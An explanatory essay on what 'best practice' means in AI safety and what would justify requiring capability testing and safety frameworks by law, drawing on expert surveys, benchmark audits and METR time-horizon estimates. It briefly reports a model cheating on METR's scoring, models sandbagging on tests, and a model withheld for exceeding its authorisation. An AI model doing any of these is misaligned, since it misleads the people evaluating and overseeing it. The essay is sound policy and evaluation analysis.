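# What "best practice" means in AI safety, and what justifies requiring a practice

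## What "best practice" means, and four reasons for adopting a practice

A best practice is a way of doing something that people in a field consider at least as good as the known alternatives. Engineers, doctors and accountants have used the term for decades. In AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems, companies and governments now apply it to measures such as testing models, guarding them against theft and reporting accidents, and legislators have made some of these measures legal duties. Calling a measure best practice makes it easier to write into law, because the law then seems to require only what sensible firms already do. Whether that is true depends on what the speaker means by the term, which varies considerably.

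One example of a practice is testing a model for dangerous capabilities before its release. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines such tests as procedures for determining whether a model has capabilities that could increase risks to public safety, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack. Testers might ask the model questions about handling a pathogen, or have it try to break into a practice network, and compare its score with a level the developer set beforehand.

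Calling this testing common is a claim about what companies do, and counting can settle it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many developers describe dangerous-capability evaluations in their safety frameworks, the published policies on how a company tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. These developers set different danger thresholds, test at different intervals and leave different margins between a test result and the threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies. Such counts show how many companies have promised to test, which is weaker evidence than a count of those that do.

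Calling the testing "recommended" means only that somebody endorses it. Calling it "best" compares it with alternatives, such as releasing a model to a few users and watching for misuse, or putting strong safeguards on every model whatever its test scores. The two claims are easy to confuse. In its issue brief *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls its recommendations best practices while conceding that the measurement science behind them is "still relatively immature". Calling the testing "required" means that a developer who skips it will face a penalty, which could be true even if few firms follow the practice, few experts like it and no evidence supports it.

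### Practices, outcomes and principles

The most careful attempt to define "best practice" comes from computer security. *Security Best Practices* (Barrera, Bellman and van Oorschot, 2022) defines a practice as "a specific means intended to achieve a given desired outcome", and a best practice as a means that people judge to be at least as good as any other widely considered means to the same outcome.

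This wording leaves the judgement of quality to a community, so two communities can hold different best practices without either being mistaken. One outcome can have several best practices, because "at least as good" allows ties. A better but obscure method does not replace a best practice until people notice it. Best practices are also specific to a purpose. Surgeons and cooks, for example, both wash their hands, but for different purposes and by different procedures.

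Barrera and colleagues distinguish practices from outcomes and principles, which are often also called practices. An outcome is a goal, such as having a strong password. A practice is an action that helps achieve it, such as enforcing a minimum length of eight characters. A principle is a general rule that experience has shown to improve results, such as limiting the damage that any one weakness can do. In AI, "the model must not help anyone to build a biological weapon" is an outcome, and "test harder where the possible harm is greater" is a principle. A practice would specify the test, who runs it, the version of the model, and the score at which the release is stopped.

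By this standard, even "test models for dangerous capabilities before release" falls short. Barrera and colleagues classify "encrypt stored passwords" as an incompletely specified practice because it names a technique but leaves out the steps, and the advice to test has the same defect. It covers a family of practices, which also explains how developers can agree that testing is common while differing over nearly every detail of it.

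Vague advice is the norm. Barrera and colleagues examined a collection of advice from which the UK government had drawn a code of practice for internet-connected consumer devices, such as cameras, door locks and thermostats. Without duplicates, it held 1,013 items from 69 documents by 49 organisations. Two of the researchers first tried sorting trial items into six categories, but they agreed on only 30 to 40 per cent of them. The team then built a decision tree of eleven yes-or-no questions. The coder asks whether an item is clear and focused, whether it helps security, whether it states an outcome more than a way of reaching one, whether it names a technique or rule, and whether it describes or implies steps to take. If it does describe or imply steps, it counts as actionable. The remaining questions sort items by feasibility and by who could carry them out.

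Of the 1,013 items, 320 (32 per cent) were actionable. Nearly all of these required a security expert or an IT specialist; an ordinary user could have carried out only three. The coder marked 259 items as not useful, 140 of them because they combined several topics. The UK government's code did worse than the collection behind it. Barrera and colleagues found only one of its thirteen guidelines actionable, although the government had presented them as "practical steps". Britain later wrote that guideline, which was against default passwords, into law.

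The exact percentage is somewhat uncertain. One author coded the full set alone, after a last trial on twenty items in which the three authors agreed 73 per cent of the time on average, counting near misses as agreement. When the coder could not decide between two answers and recorded both, the item counted as actionable if either answer was, which raised the percentage. Counting the 140 unfocused items as not actionable lowered it, since they might have yielded usable advice if the researchers had split them up. But the share would have stayed below half even if all 140 had counted as actionable. The larger limitation is that Barrera and colleagues measured the wording of advice, not whether manufacturers who receive actionable advice build safer devices.

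Before advice becomes a duty, it matters whether the advice specifies steps or only an outcome. A firm can follow specified steps, and an independent auditor can compare them with the firm's records. A firm given only an outcome has to find the means itself. If no known method achieves the outcome, the firm can comply only by luck. Barrera and colleagues argue that advice should not count as a practice at all if how to carry it out is still an open research problem.

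They also concede that auditors can verify some outcomes, and that some practices leave no visible trace. If a device must hold no personal data when it changes hands, an auditor can inspect its memory for zeros. But a programmer who follows good advice adds a random string to each password before scrambling it, and someone who sees only the scrambled result cannot tell whether the programmer did so. What an auditor can check depends on what the developer lets the auditor see. With access to the records and the model, an auditor can confirm that a developer ran a capability test, and can repeat it. Nobody can confirm in the same way that a model will never contribute to a catastrophe, and a year without one is poor evidence when the event would be rare in any case.

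### What people mean by "best"

Few writers define "best practice" before using the term. The engineers who set the internet's technical rules publish a series of documents called Best Current Practice, but Barrera and colleagues point out that its founding document does not define "best practice". They find conflicting definitions elsewhere.

In one usage, which Barrera and colleagues trace to a study of cloud-computing providers, a security mechanism becomes a best practice when a large part of the industry has implemented it. They find a more defensive use of the same meaning in a dispute over bank customers' losses to fraud. The bank's representative said it reviewed its policies to keep them in line with best practices, which Barrera and colleagues take to mean that its customer agreements were no worse than its competitors'. But wide use proves little about quality. Storing passwords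 as plain readable text, for example, has long been common even though it is a bad idea.

McGraw, a writer on software security, describes best practices as those that experts expound and practitioners adopt. This gives expert judgement more weight than the number of people who use a practice, though experts can agree on something that nobody has tested. King defines a best practice as one that has "proven effective when used by one or more organizations" and can therefore be expected to work for others. Of the definitions that Barrera and colleagues collect, only King's requires a record of success. Success at a single organisation would satisfy it, though, and it is an inference that the practice would also work at another.

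Garfinkel and his co-authors define best practices as those that security practitioners generally accept as giving a reasonable level of security at a reasonable cost. Under this definition, practitioners may call something a best practice even though they know a more expensive practice is better. That would surprise a member of the public who heard that a company followed best practice in testing for bioweapons risk.

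A developer could therefore call its capability tests best practice and mean that rivals run similar tests, that specialists approve of them, that the tests have caught problems, or that they are good value. Each claim needs its own support. The next section covers how far experts agree about such tests and what the evidence shows.

### From emerging practice to state of the art

Official documents use several related terms that suggest a ranking of practices, with emerging practice at the bottom. An emerging practice looks promising and is gaining recognition among experts but is not yet established. In October 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* offered companies "promising ideas", with the warning that processes and practice were still evolving. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025), published by the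 UK AI Security Institute (AISI), identified emerging practices in risk assessment, risk mitigation and governance, and presented them as a starting point for discussion. In its October 2026 post "Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development", AISI still treated best practice in this field as something to build, and undertook to work with industry and others to develop the practices it considered most urgent.

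"Good practice" has two different meanings. Barrera and colleagues use it for a practice that improves security, though better ones may exist. The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law, uses it as a legal term. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines good practice as the standards for controlling risk that HSE has judged to satisfy the law when a firm applies them properly to a relevant case. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a guide for inspectors, calls relevant good practice "the minimum compliance standard". Best practice, by contrast, "usually means a standard of risk control above the legal minimum".

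HSE therefore normally requires firms to follow good practice but treats best practice as optional. On this usage, a regulator that made best practice compulsory would turn it into good practice. HSE recognises a practice as good only if it takes account of the risks, costs and technical feasibility, and has been written down or clearly established by an industry. The practice should also remove hazards at their source where possible, and rely as little as it can on procedures and protective equipment. Where a single event could harm large numbers of people, good practice may not be enough, and HSE expects firms to consider what else would reduce the risk and to do it if it is reasonably practicable.

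A consensus standard is a document that the members of a standards body have agreed on. Barrera and colleagues use the broader term "formal standard" for a documented specification that some authority endorses, usually in enough detail for an auditor to judge conformity. Endorsement normally implies acceptable quality, but a standard may have a different purpose. Railways need a standard gauge so that trains fit the tracks, and choosing the best gauge is secondary. HSE may recognise the standards of international bodies such as ISO and IEC as good practice, which is one way a voluntary document acquires legal force.

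The highest level is the state of the art, a term Barrera and colleagues reserve for practices that people consider superior to all others, even if few have adopted them, perhaps because they are expensive or complicated. The EU's code for general-purpose AI also ranks the state of the art above best practice.

Barrera and colleagues sort the terms along three separate dimensions: how good a practice is, how common it is, and whether some authority has stipulated it. The terms therefore don't fit neatly on a single scale. "Emerging practice" and "state of the art" may describe the same test, with the first term referring to its acceptance and the second to its quality. A practice can move up on one dimension without moving up on the others, and a good deal of confusion in AI policy comes from treating evidence of one kind of status as evidence of another.

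### Four grounds for a practice

Calling model testing "state of the art" does little to explain why a developer should do it. It helps to sort the reasons people offer into four grounds: normative, pragmatic, empirical and political. This is an analytic distinction rather than an established classification, and most real arguments draw on more than one.

The normative reason for adopting a practice is that developers owe it to the people exposed to the risk, whatever other firms do. Someone who might die in an epidemic that a model helped to start did not choose the model, gains nothing from its early release and cannot inspect it, while the developer can inspect it before the danger exists. If this argument works, it applies even to a developer whose competitors all refuse to test. But it supports a duty of care more firmly than it supports any particular test, because a developer might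 meet that duty by treating every new model as dangerous and guarding it accordingly.

The pragmatic reason for adopting a practice is that it is feasible and affordable, or that it makes the work of different firms comparable and easy to check. Barrera and colleagues imagine a practice with 300 perfectly clear steps that take fourteen years to complete, which nobody would call best. The central test in British safety law includes the same consideration, requiring employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* cites a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment for the point that this requires less than everything physically possible. The employer weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it. The pragmatic case for capability tests is that a developer can run them on a finished model before launch, and that a regulator could compare the results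 if several developers ran the same test. None of this shows that the tests detect what they are meant to detect, since a test may be easy to run and compare but still be poor.

The empirical ground for adopting a practice is evidence that it reduces harm or detects danger better than the alternatives. For capability testing, evidence on whether the tests work would include cases in which testers found an ability the developer had not suspected, comparisons between test results and what users later managed to do with the model, and failures, above all models that passed and should not have. Expert opinion has some weight as a substitute for such evidence, and more when the experts have had feedback on their earlier judgements.

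The last reason for adopting a practice is political: a body entitled to decide has adopted it, or the parties whose consent is needed have agreed to it. At the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, sixteen companies undertook to publish safety frameworks, and four more have joined since. A developer that signed has a reason to keep to the undertaking even if it now doubts its value. A legislature may also decide on precaution when the evidence is thin, and its authority to do so does not depend on being right about the science. But parties may agree to a practice for reasons other than its merit. Bellman and van Oorschot (2020), in *Best Practices for IoT Security*, doubt that anyone could establish an objectively best practice for all circumstances, and conclude that the label comes from consensus. They add that a company with a stake in a practice may try to build that consensus for its own gain.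 For example, a developer that already runs an expensive test would have an interest in making its smaller rivals run it too.

A practice can have excellent evidence behind it but no authority, and one that every leading company has signed on to can still lack evidence. The popular senses of "best practice" don't supply all four reasons either. Wide use, for example, suggests that a practice is feasible but little else.

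### From recommending to requiring

A requirement is a practice that a developer must follow or face a legal or contractual penalty. It matters most for developers that would ignore a recommendation, because the others would have adopted the practice anyway. Requiring a practice is therefore harder to justify than recommending it. The reasons have to hold for a developer that has considered the practice and decided against it, perhaps because it thinks the practice is useless or only because it thinks the practice is expensive.

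When testers' access to AI models depends on developers' goodwill, it can lapse for reasons unrelated to safety. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (Indian Express, October 2026) reports that Britain's AISI receives models before deployment under voluntary agreements with the major developers. According to reports in September 2026, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. AISI wrote that month that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. By 12 October, the minister for AI had announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British statute could have made testing a condition of selling the model in Britain, but it would not necessarily have secured access despite a request from the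 White House.

Requirements also apply uniformly. This is fair to competitors but causes problems where circumstances differ, because best practices, as defined above, depend on context. A rule that suits a company with thousands of staff may be pointless or ruinous for one with thirty. Penalties give firms a reason to comply, but also to produce the cheapest paperwork that proves compliance. Requirements are also hard to withdraw. HSE expects good practice to change as technology improves, costs fall, knowledge of a hazard grows or people become less willing to accept a risk. A recommending body can respond by issuing a new edition, whereas a legislature has to find time to change the law and enough votes to pass the change.

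Lawmakers therefore face a dilemma over how much detail to put into the law. Barrera and colleagues want requirements to consist of practices or standards rather than outcomes or principles, so that the people bound by them know what to do. But the more exact the steps, the sooner they go out of date. One option is to keep the duty general and put the technical detail in a separate document that experts can revise. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) addresses the same problem for AI by considering how specific each of the nine practices on the UK government's 2023 list should be in legislation, in regulation and in voluntary standards.

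*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey of expert opinion on artificial general intelligence, contains a simple model of how a practice reaches the statute book. Companies experiment, best practices emerge, the best practices inform standards, and the standards pass into law. In that order a practice has some time to prove itself before anyone has to follow it. The model covers one path among several, however, and a practice can become binding by any of these routes:

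- Statute: a legislature writes the practice into law and attaches a penalty.
- Reference to an outside standard: the law obliges firms to follow a document that another body writes and maintains.
- Presumption of compliance: a firm that follows an approved document counts as having obeyed the law, and a firm that departs from it must show that it complied in some other way, as with the Approved Codes of Practice in British workplace safety.
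- Negligence: after an injury, a court decides that a reasonable firm would have adopted the practice, and awards damages against one that did not.
- Enforceable promise: a company commits itself to the practice in a contract or a public statement, and a court or regulator holds it to its word.

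## Testing models before release: what experts agree on and what the evidence shows

Few AI safety practices have as much support in expert surveys as testing a model for dangerous capabilities before its release, and EU law already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them. But experts answered those surveys when developers had only begun to run such tests, and the evidence about the tests since then is less encouraging than the survey results.

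### The 2023 survey

The best-known evidence of this support is *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, by Jonas Schuett and six colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI. In April and May 2023 they invited 92 experts to say what "AGI labs" should do, and 51 answered. They used the term for companies that aim to build AI as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. They counted OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among these, and added Microsoft and Meta because both companies do similar research.

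Respondents rated 50 statements about what AGI labs should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The median respondent finished in 11 minutes. On average, 85.2 per cent of respondents agreed somewhat or strongly with a statement, and 4.6 per cent disagreed. The mean score was 1.39.

Five practices had the highest scores, between 1.8 and 1.9:

- assessing risks before deployment
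- evaluating models for dangerous capabilities
- commissioning outside audits of models
- restricting who can use a powerful model and how
- commissioning outside "red teams", people who attack a model to find its weaknesses

For each of these, 50 of the 51 respondents (98 per cent) agreed. Nobody disagreed with dangerous-capability evaluations, so the remaining respondent was neutral or did not know. Monitoring deployed systems and reviewing research for possible harms before publishing it also reached 98 per cent agreement, but had slightly lower average scores.

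Support was weaker when a statement applied the same idea to a harder case. Assessing risks before deployment scored 1.9. Treating a significant update like a new model, which would mean repeating the assessment, scored only 1.1, and 13.7 per cent of respondents disagreed with it. Treating a model's use inside the company like an external release, with a risk assessment first, scored 1.0. The least popular statement, that labs should notify other labs before deploying a powerful model, scored 0.4, which is still on the positive side of the scale.

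### What the agreement can show

The 51 respondents were not a random sample. The researchers chose sectors, then organisations within them, then people within those organisations, and finally added some individuals from elsewhere. They judged expertise mainly by publications and positions, and also considered availability and willingness to take part. The 98 per cent figure therefore describes only this group, and a margin of error for AI experts in general can't be soundly calculated from it. The researchers concede that they probably favoured people they already knew, and suggest that later surveys include specialists from fields such as safety engineering, aviation and nuclear power.

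About half the respondents worked at AGI labs, and they were more favourable than the rest, with a mean score of 1.54 compared with 1.36 for people in civil society and 1.16 for academics. The researchers took this to suggest that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more strongly. But some of the statements came from what labs were already doing or planned to do, so lab employees may partly have been endorsing their employers' policies. One reviewer for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, raised this possibility in *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety*. The other worried in *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) that safety-minded people were over-represented. Both still thought the survey valuable.

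The word "should" also leaves much open. Someone who agreed that labs should evaluate dangerous capabilities might have meant an afternoon of multiple-choice questions or six months of laboratory work. The statement did not specify a test, a pass mark or what a lab should do after a bad result. It also gave no date, so some respondents may have meant immediately and others only as AGI approaches. The researchers kept the statements abstract on purpose and call the resulting agreement "a feature, not a bug", because others can work out the details of a practice once it has broad support. They acknowledge that more specific statements would probably have received less agreement.

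None of the statements specified what labs would have to give up to adopt the practice. One of The Unjournal's reviewers asked whether respondents would still support red teaming or outside audits that significantly delayed a product. Legislatures face a similar question. A respondent could also believe that every lab should run these tests and still oppose any government requirement to do so.

The larger problem is that the experts' agreement is not evidence that testing works. The researchers did not ask why respondents agreed. Respondents may have been relying on test results, a sense of what developers owe the public, or a belief that testing can do no harm. Few test results existed. OpenAI had commissioned an outside group to look for risky behaviour in GPT-4 before its release, but nobody had tested many models and then followed them after release to learn whether the results were correct.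 People who recommended tests therefore had little feedback on whether their recommendations were good.

Still, the survey showed that a knowledgeable group, including many people who would have to do the work, had no strong objection to testing in principle, which makes it politically easier to require. The researchers also held a workshop with 21 participants, who raised the lack of good criteria for judging dangerous-capability evaluations as one of the obstacles.

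### Surveys since 2023

In a later survey, run in September and October 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts directly about the weaknesses of testing. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) also covered thresholds, the points at which a developer should take further precautions. The team invited 379 people, mostly from a network of policy experts run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, along with AI researchers from universities and companies. Of these, 166 took part, but fewer than 120 reached the questions about testing.

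Support for testing held up in this broader group. On the same scale from −2 to 2, respondents gave 1.46 to checking before deployment whether a system exceeds any threshold, 1.41 to checking at regular intervals, and 1.30 to checking whenever a new version appears. But they also agreed, at 1.21, that the limitations of existing evaluations make it hard to set capability thresholds and to tell whether a model has crossed them. They agreed more strongly that conflicts of interest could influence the thresholds (1.54) and that companies might play down risks to stay below them (1.44). They preferred accredited outside bodies (1.28) to the companies (0.79) as judges of whether a model had crossed a threshold.

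Private-sector respondents again differed from the others, but in a different way. They gave the statement about the limits of evaluations 0.67, compared with 1.46 among everyone else. They were also less supportive of notifying an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.5, compared with 1.33). There may have been similar reluctance in 2023. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, the statement that labs should notify a state actor before deploying a powerful model scored 0.5 among people at AGI labs, 1.0 in civil society and 1.5 among academics, though the difference was not statistically significant. The two surveys used different samples and statements, so these figures don't show that anyone changed their mind.

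Respondents to the 2024 survey also agreed that governments should be able to enforce thresholds (1.46), although Schuett and colleagues note that some may have misread the statement, and that a questionnaire about thresholds may have implied that thresholds are desirable. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 international experts, but its subject is which risks matter most. An expert who ranks biological weapons first may still not know which test would show that a model helps to make them.

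### What the industry recommends

The most detailed advice on how to test models comes from the companies that do it. The Frontier Model Forum compiled its early best practices from interviews and workshops with safety experts at its member firms, and it gives a reason for each. It recommends that testers consult specialists in the relevant danger, because a test based on a mistaken idea of how an attack would unfold measures the wrong thing. It also recommends testing the finished product as well as the underlying model, since safeguards change how a product behaves. Finally, it says testers should often measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what is already available, which is small if the model only repeats what anyone can find with a search engine.

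Another recommendation is to put each task to the model in several ways, because small changes in the wording of a question can change the score a great deal. Testers should also examine both ordinary use and deliberate attacks, because each reveals problems that the other misses. The Forum suggests publishing some test questions and keeping the rest secret. Publishing questions makes a test easier for outsiders to check, but the questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they have memorised the answers.

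These reasons are sensible, and each identifies a way a test can mislead, but none comes with measurements of how much the practice improves a test's accuracy. The Forum calls the science immature and concedes that researchers have little scientific consensus to draw on. The advice also varies in how specific it is. A tester can ask a question in several ways, and an auditor can check that this was done, but "a nuanced approach" to transparency is too vague to carry out or check.

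The Frontier Model Forum's later technical report describes three common kinds of assessment. The kind that takes the fewest resources compares a new model's scores with those of an older model the developer already judged safe enough to release. If the new model does consistently worse on biology questions, for example, the developer infers that it is no more dangerous. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model can supply a particular skill that experts think attackers need, and often lack, to cause serious harm. If novices mostly fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills, testers check whether the model can supply those skills. The most ambitious kind is a threat simulation, in which novices attempt a harmless version of a long sequence of steps, some with the model and some without, and testers compare how many succeed.

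A developer can move from one kind to the next as a model becomes more capable, though the Forum says the kinds may overlap in practice. Automated question sets are quick to run but often give an incomplete picture of what a model can do. Trials with human participants take longer and cost more, but come closer to measuring the real danger. The Forum says that methods other than its three kinds may be equally valid if they rigorously connect evidence to a conclusion about safety. That view is hard to reconcile with a law that prescribes one test.

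### Whether a test measures the capability

Estimates of what a model can do can depend heavily on how testers score cheating. METR, an organisation that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks, expresses its results as a time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR published estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated.

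The lowest figure is little more than a working day and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. If a law had required extra safeguards for models with a horizon above 40 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed them would have depended on the scoring rule. Neither extreme is obviously right. Cheating doesn't show whether a model can do the task, so counting the attempt as a success overstates the model's ability, and counting it as a failure may understate it. METR did not regard the figures as robust, and had already warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

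The cheating is also a finding, perhaps a more important one than the time horizon, because a model that looks for ways around the scoring in a test may do the same in real work. But the test was meant to measure the model's ability, while cheating shows how it tends to behave, and one number is not enough to describe both.

Test questions can also be defective. The Frontier Model Forum lists SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, among the benchmarks commonly used for autonomous capabilities. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used version. According to The Decoder's report, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the company examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve. It found that at least 59.4 per cent of them (about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole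 benchmark) had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

These two defects distort the score in opposite directions. Remembering a solution makes a model look more capable than it is, while having a correct solution rejected by the checker makes it look less capable. The two errors may not cancel out, and nobody can tell from the score alone which had more effect. An inflated score is embarrassing for a company advertising its model, but in a safety test a score that is too low is the more serious error, because it can lead the developer to leave off safeguards that the model needs.

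A model may also score low on a test despite having the ability being tested. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to check whether a model did badly because it refused to answer or because it deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers may also have given the model poor instructions or too few tools. Dangerous-capability tests are therefore better for detecting a dangerous ability than for ruling one out, since a high score obtained honestly shows that the model has the ability, while a low score shows only that these testers did not bring it out.

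### Whether a test predicts harm

Even an accurate measurement may be a poor guide to harm outside the test. A model that answers difficult questions about viruses might not help a beginner do laboratory work, which depends on manual skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong. The most direct evidence comes from a randomised laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which resembles the Forum's threat simulation. They assigned 153 novices to work on biology tasks either with AI models or with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the whole set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group.

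The trial found no benefit from the AI models, but it was too small to rule out a large one. If the groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded in one and five in the other. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better, and the upper end would mean that AI nearly doubled the success rate. A trial would need around 320 people in each group, about four times as many as took part, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent.

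The models also date from mid-2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since. A null result for an old model is weak evidence about a new one, and trials with people take so long that their results will usually be out of date by the time anyone can use them. The outcome measured was also still some way from real harm. A real attacker might have accomplices, more time and some training, and would have to do much more than complete a set of laboratory exercises.

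The trial undermines the common assumption that a high score on written biology questions proves a model would make novices dangerous, but it does not rule out that danger. A regulator setting a pass mark for a biology benchmark would need to know how scores relate to what people can achieve with the model, and the trial's nine completions are too few to establish that.

### Whether results change decisions

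A test reduces harm only if someone acts on the result. The developer might withhold the model, restrict who can use it or add safeguards. Developers' safety frameworks are supposed to tie test results to such decisions.

Experts agree less about these consequences than about the tests. In the *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* survey, pausing development after finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities scored 1.6. It scored 1.4 among people at AGI labs and 1.9 among the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Schuett and colleagues later found broad support, at 1.23, for adding safeguards when a model crosses a capability threshold, but pausing when the developer cannot provide adequate safeguards scored only 0.83. Respondents also agreed, at 1.13, that it is still unclear which safeguards would be adequate for which capabilities, so a developer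 can have no agreed response even when a good test gives an alarming result.

At least one test result appears to have stopped a release. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. Withholding a product is costly, so a company that does it because of a safety test is taking the test seriously.

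The case supports a narrower claim than it might seem to. The test result concerned the model's tendency to exceed its instructions, which is different from an ability such as designing a weapon. The decision also came at the end of a summer of serious incidents with AI agents, which gave OpenAI other reasons to be cautious. And one cancelled release doesn't show how often developers ignore such results. Finding that out would require a list of worrying test results and what each developer did about them. Developers hold that information, and they have an interest in publicising the times they held back a release.

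### How far common benchmarks cover the risks in EU rules

A regulator might try to avoid these difficulties by requiring developers to run the benchmarks they already use. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared what such benchmarks cover with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which names four large-scale risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The code also lists capabilities and tendencies that could contribute to these risks, and the study used 13 capabilities and nine tendencies as its categories.

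The researchers reviewed the public documents of five large developers to see which benchmarks they reported, and selected five of those benchmarks. They added a newer and harder one, Humanity's Last Exam, bringing the total to 194,955 questions. An AI model then assigned each question to the categories it tested. To check this method, experts labelled 597 questions by hand, and the researchers chose the AI model that agreed best with the experts. Its agreement score was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

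Most questions tested whether a model makes things up, performs unreliably or shows bias. Only 31 concerned offensive cyber capabilities and 17 CBRN weapons. None tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research. Prandi and colleagues then judged which categories are relevant to each of the four risks and added up the questions.

| Risk named in the EU code | Matching questions | Share of all questions | What most of them test |
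|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | False statements and bias |
| CBRN weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | General tendencies towards harmful or unlawful conduct |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | Tendency to suggest or assist unlawful acts |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | Mostly knowledge of ethical theories |

Even these figures overstate how many questions test for these risks. Of the 844 questions matched to loss of control, 813 fall under "misalignment", and most of those come from philosophy examinations. A model can answer them correctly and still deceive its users. The large figure for manipulation is also too high, because only 642 of those questions test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. The totals count a question twice if it belongs to two categories, so the shares are approximate.

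The choice of benchmarks matters more than these details. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench, although these are relevant to what a model can do by itself. Their six benchmarks also did not include the SecureBio test, which their own review found that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported. Two benchmarks that the Frontier Model Forum lists as common in biological assessments were missing too, one on practical biology research and one on knowledge that could help someone make weapons. MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, supplied 59 per cent of the questions, so it is not surprising that the collection provides little information about cyberattacks.

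The check on the AI model is also limited, because a sample of 597 would probably contain no questions about CBRN weapons if they really are as rare as 17 in 194,955. So the high agreement scores can't show how well the model recognises the rarest and most important categories. The model might have missed some of these questions, but it would have had to miss a great many to change the overall result.

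The researchers defend their selection by saying they wanted to examine the evidence companies publish most often. They know that developers also commission specialised, often confidential tests, and they see it as part of the problem that those tests play no role in public accountability. This is a fair point, but it limits the finding. They showed that a developer could publish excellent results on several of the best-known benchmarks while telling the public almost nothing about the worst risks, not that nobody tests for those risks.

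### What the evidence supports requiring

No study compares the harm done by tested models with that done by similar untested ones, so the empirical case for requiring any test is indirect. It rests mainly on the fact that a test can reveal an ability or tendency that the developer would otherwise have overlooked. Even a test that misses a good deal has some value, because the developer can act on the dangers it does reveal before release, rather than waiting for users to find them.

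The strongest argument against requiring tests before release is that a poor test may be worse than none, because a company that passes an official test may relax, and so may its customers and its regulator. False reassurance does less damage if the law requires a developer to add safeguards after a bad result but does not let it remove any after a good one. Under such a rule, some harmless models will carry safeguards they don't need despite their low scores. This is easier to justify for the most capable models than for small ones that score well below models already in wide use.

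On this reasoning, the evidence is enough to require developers of the most capable models to test for named dangers before release, but not to require a particular test with a fixed pass mark. METR's result shows that the choice of scoring rule can put the same model above or below almost any pass mark. The software benchmark had been in use for years before its faulty questions were discovered, and the laboratory trial was too small to connect a test score with real ability. A fixed test would also give developers a reason to train for it. Respondents to the survey by Schuett and colleagues agreed, at 1.20, that a threshold can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

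A bare duty to test has the opposite defect, because it specifies no steps and a developer could satisfy it with the cheapest set of questions available. Based on the known failures, the law could require the developer to record which version of the model it tested, what tools and instructions the model had, how many attempts the model made, and how the testers scored refusals and cheating. The developer could also have to set its danger level before seeing the results and explain afterwards what it decided. An auditor can check all of this before anyone has settled which test is best, and other researchers can learn from the records when a test proves wrong.

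A common test would also have the practical benefit of letting regulators compare models. It could trigger closer examination of a model even if it were not good enough to decide whether the model is safe. Part of the question set could be kept secret, and a body other than the developers could be responsible for replacing faulty or outdated questions. Much better evidence would be needed before the test alone could decide whether a model is released, including trials large enough to show that models with higher scores actually help people do more harm.

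## Developers' safety frameworks: from company policy to state law

Safety frameworks, which tie a developer's test results to its decisions, went from a single company's policy to a legal duty in California in two years. The legislature justified the duty partly by calling the frameworks an industry best practice.

### From one company to twelve

METR, which produced the time-horizon estimates, proposed this kind of policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. In a typical early policy, as *From Principles to Rules* describes it, the developer lists capabilities that would call for extra safeguards, promises to test for those capabilities, says which safeguards it would add if it found them, and promises to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place.

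In 2023, advocates justified safety frameworks mainly on normative grounds, arguing that a company that builds something dangerous ought to keep the danger at an acceptable level. The frameworks were also practical, because a developer could keep building while its models were weak and pay for expensive precautions only once a test showed that a model needed them. Nobody had evidence that frameworks reduced harm, because no developer had yet worked under one for long.

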